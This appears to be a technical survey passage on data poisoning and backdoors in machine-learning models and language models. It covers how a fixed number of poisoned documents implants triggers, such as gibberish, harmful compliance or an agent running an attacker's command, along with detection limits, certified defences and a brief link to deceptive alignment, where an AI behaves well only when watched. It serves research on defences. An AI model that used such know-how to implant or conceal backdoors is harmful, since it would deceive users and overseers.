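The theorems about filtering prove that the estimated mean is accurate, but a filter can stop while poisoned examples remain, if they lie close to the inliers or cancel one another out. Proving that the filter removes the poison also requires the poison to be separated from the clean data, as in Tran and colleagues' lemma. Neither kind of theorem covers how a trained model responds to a trigger, and a network can learn a rule from a few examples that hardly affect any average.

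An average may hardly move even when many training examples are poisoned. In Tran and colleagues' bird and cat examples, one image in eleven was poisoned, but the class's mean representation shifted by only about 8% of its length.

Removing most of the poison does not settle how the model will behave either, as Le and colleagues found with code models.

### Backdoors from a fixed number of documents

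In large language models, the poisoned share can be far smaller. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a standard ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and ran every combination with three random seeds.

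Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. With 250 documents, models of every size learned the backdoor, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

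The same was true of fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate. The poisoned models still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well as unpoisoned models on standard benchmarks.

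The pretraining experiments did not test whether the backdoor would survive later safety training, though more training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor in another model. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to implant a hidden action in an AI agent. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, but no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded.

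Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an agent run an attacker's command even after clean post-training. When they poisoned 0.1% of a 4-billion-parameter model's pretraining data, the more effective of two triggers produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts. When they poisoned 0.0005%, the success rate was much lower but still above zero.

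### How far away must the poison lie?

If m of n documents are poisoned, the corruption fraction ε is m/n. Tran and colleagues' lemma guarantees separation when the clean and poisoned means are at least √(6/ε) = √(6n/m) standard deviations apart. If m stays fixed while the data set grows a hundredfold, the required distance grows tenfold.

The table gives this distance in units of σ, the largest standard deviation of either group in any direction. The last two columns show what happens if the poison is only 10σ from the clean mean.

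| Corruption fraction | Distance the lemma requires | Shift of the mean at 10σ | Variance added at 10σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ | 1σ | 9σ² |
| 1% | 24.5σ | 0.1σ | 1σ² |
| 0.1% | 77σ | 0.01σ | 0.1σ² |
| One in a million | 2,450σ | 0.00001σ | 0.0001σ² |

(At 10%, the proof needs a constant slightly larger than 6.) Points at 10σ that make up one millionth of the data have almost no effect on the mean or the covariance, so they would not trigger a filter.

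If ε is the share of tokens, the 250 documents would have to lie about 410σ from the clean text for Souly and colleagues' smallest model and about 1,900σ for their largest. The distances in the bird and cat examples were about 4σ and 6σ.

The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so detection may succeed at much shorter distances. Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a network represents each document by 4,096 numbers. The lemma requires a distance of about 1,550σ. If the clean representations were Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, the top eigenvector would begin to turn towards the poison once the added variance exceeded √(4,096/100,000,000)σ² = 0.0064σ², which happens at a distance of about 51σ.

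This estimate is optimistic because real representations vary much more in some directions than in others. But a detector does not have to use the covariance. The nearest-neighbour method described earlier, for example, found poison in image–caption data when only 0.01% of the pairs were poisoned.

### Can anyone tell a backdoor from an ordinary feature?

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection. The altered pictures still showed cats, so their unchanged labels were still correct. A network trained on these pictures was more likely to classify photographs of other things as cats when a hat appeared in them.

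An untampered collection in which the same cats really wore hats could be identical to the poisoned one. A detector that uses only the data must therefore treat the two alike, so it will either miss the attack or flag genuine photographs. Proofs of the lower bounds for mean estimation use the same kind of argument, in which two different situations produce the same data.

An attacker may not need to alter the training set. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make a network trained on ordinary ImageNet classify it as "tennis ball". Deer antlers have a similar effect on networks trained on CIFAR-10.

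If hats make a network label pictures as cats, removing the pictures with hats may be worthwhile no matter who put the hats there. But the defender is then looking for features with too much influence, and some influential features are useful. For instance, a few photographs of a rare dog breed can greatly improve a network's accuracy on that breed.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

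The same paper suggests an assumption that makes detection possible again. For a feature that appears in k training examples, let g(k) be how strongly the network favours the given label, on average, on other examples with that feature. The feature's strength is

g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of one more example. A successful backdoor must be strong for some k, because the network ignores the trigger when k is zero and responds to it when all the poison is present. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than every other feature found in the same number of examples.

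To measure these effects, the researchers trained 100,000 networks for each attack, each on a random subset of CIFAR-10. They then estimated how much every training example influences the network's output on every other example, and looked for the group whose members most strongly support one another's labels. They prove that this group is exactly the poisoned set if the trigger is stronger than its rivals by a large enough margin and the estimated influences are accurate enough. This guarantees removal without requiring the poisoned examples to be far from the clean ones in any representation.

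Finding the best group exactly is NP-hard in general, so the experiments used an approximate search and deleted the 10% or 20% of examples with the highest scores. Across eight attacks, the retrained networks correctly classified 83–85% of images with the trigger, up from 11–76% without a defence. With spectral signatures, this accuracy was 31% or lower in three of the attacks. Another defence, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help the network classify clean ones, did slightly better than the new method on six attacks but reached only 71% on one of the others.

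The strongest-feature assumption failed at first in one attack, which poisoned 5% of the images. Random halves of the data presumably contained enough poison for the networks to learn the backdoor fully, so an extra poisoned example made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem.

### Checking inputs for triggers

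A defender can also ignore the training data and examine each input when it reaches the model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this approach as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f that labels each input 0 or 1.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class of functions. It must give the trigger a different label from f but agree with f on all but a small share q of inputs.
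4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which it is.

This attacker can rewrite the model at will, which is more than data poisoning allows. In most real attacks the attacker chooses the trigger, but here the attacker has no control over it. The game needs this restriction because otherwise f and f* could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

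With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension V of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. The defender's best probability of winning is 1 minus a term of order Vq, or one half, whichever is larger, so detection is reliable only if q is much smaller than 1/V.

To do this, the defender labels about 1/(5q) random inputs with the suspect function and learns a new function from them. The sample probably contains no input on which f and f* disagree, so the new function is unlikely to pick up the backdoor. The defender uses the new function to predict the label of the suspicious input, repeats the procedure with fresh samples, and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the suspect function's answer. With V = 1,000 and q = one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the probability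 of a mistake is provably at most about 1.5%.

For neural networks, V generally grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, the result is therefore useful only against backdoors that change far fewer than one input in a billion.

The learning step in this proof also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for every class of functions that has a fast learning algorithm. But under two cryptographic assumptions, they prove that no fast defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The attacker uses obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that no fast algorithm can distinguish two that behave identically. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) had already shown that a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored model that looks exactly like an honestly trained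 one. The defender in the game has an advantage over someone who inspects only the model, because the defender is also given an input that may be the trigger.

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, although trained networks can be hard to interpret for other reasons. They also give an example where defence is easier than learning. A decision tree labels an input by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about it. If the inputs are random strings of bits, an attacker who wants to change the labels of very few inputs must use a long series of questions to single them out. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of facing 20 or more questions, so the defender can reject any input that does.

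Their interest in backdoors comes from an analogy with deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well only when it appears to be in training. In that case, the trigger isn't chosen at random. Training a new model from the suspect one may not help either, since a similar learning process would have caused the problem.

### What does a certified defence prove?

Certified defences make guarantees about a trained model's predictions without identifying the poisoned examples. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) defines a prediction as robust if it stays the same under every corruption within a stated budget. The budget can limit the number of training examples changed, the size of each change, and any change to the test input. If an attack stayed within the budget, a robust prediction is the same as it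 would have been with clean training data.

The simplest certificates use voting. The defender divides the training set into parts, trains a model on each, and takes the most common prediction. Replacing one example affects only one model, and a changed vote reduces the winner's lead by at most two. Suppose 620 of 1,000 models predict "bird" and 300 predict "plane". The lead is 320 votes, so an attacker cannot change the result by replacing 159 or fewer examples.

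This certificate depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share, so adding clean data does not weaken it. But covering 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore at least 501 models. Splitting the 260 billion tokens of Souly and colleagues' largest experiments among them would give each about 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the original.

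Accuracy also suffers because many useful features appear in only a few examples, and most of the models are trained on none of those examples. According to *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, voting defences that remain accurate can therefore certify robustness against only a small number of poisoned examples.

Instead of dividing the data, a defender can train each model on a random sample. Suppose each sample consists of 500 draws with replacement from 50,000 examples, and the attacker has changed ten of these. The probability that a sample contains any of the ten is

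1 − (1 − 10/50,000)^500 ≈ 9.5%.

The attack can therefore change the expected vote share of any answer by at most 9.5 percentage points, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 19 points. In practice, the defender must train enough models to estimate the vote shares reliably.

Rose and Oprea combine random sampling with random noise in the features, labels and test inputs. The noise makes the original and altered examples harder to distinguish, which helps against attackers who can make only small changes. Their method bounds the effect of each source of randomness separately and combines the bounds, so a new kind of noise does not require a proof from scratch. The method covers attackers who replace examples but not those who add or delete them.

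Some certificates apply to ordinary training without voting or noise. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives a method that certifies a result if and only if no attack within the budget could change it. Mixed-integer programs can take exponential time to solve, so the method is hard to use on large models. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) provides certificates against attackers who can change a small number of examples by any amount.

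None of these certificates proves that an answer is correct. If the clean data would have produced a harmful model, its harmful answers can be certified too.

### When the corruption is random

Much of the corruption in web data is accidental, and bounds designed for an adversary overstate the harm it can do. Contrastive learning trains a model to give matching images and captions similar representations and to push other pairs apart. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Pareek, Oh and Du, 2025) analyses this training when a fraction ε of the captions belong to unrelated images.

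In their simplified linear model, the result depends on a matrix, the average product of image and caption vectors. If matched pairs contribute a matrix M, the average is (1 − ε)M, because an image and an unrelated caption are independent and contribute zero on average. Corruption therefore weakens the signal without changing its direction, much as random text did to the steering vectors.

Ignoring factors that do not involve ε or n, the error without filtering is of order

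1/((1 − ε)√n).

It falls to zero as n grows, even if 90% of the captions are wrong, whereas a typical bound from robust statistics, √(d/n) + ε, never falls below ε.

Filtering reduces the error further, to order 1/√((1 − ε)n). The method trains a first model on half of the data, uses it to score how well image and caption match in each pair of the other half, and then trains a second model on the high-scoring pairs. When very few pairs match, the error no longer depends on ε, provided that n is at least of order d/(1 − ε)². If 30% of the pairs match, then by these formulas filtering should reduce the error by a factor of about 1.8. In a simulation with that share, keeping the higher-scoring half of the pairs reduced it by a factor of 1.9.

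When matches are rare, this filter can do better than deleting every mismatched pair, because it keeps random captions that happen to suit their images and so still carry useful information. Deliberate poison does not cancel out as random mismatches do, because an attacker can build the same association into every poisoned example, as happened with the 250 documents.
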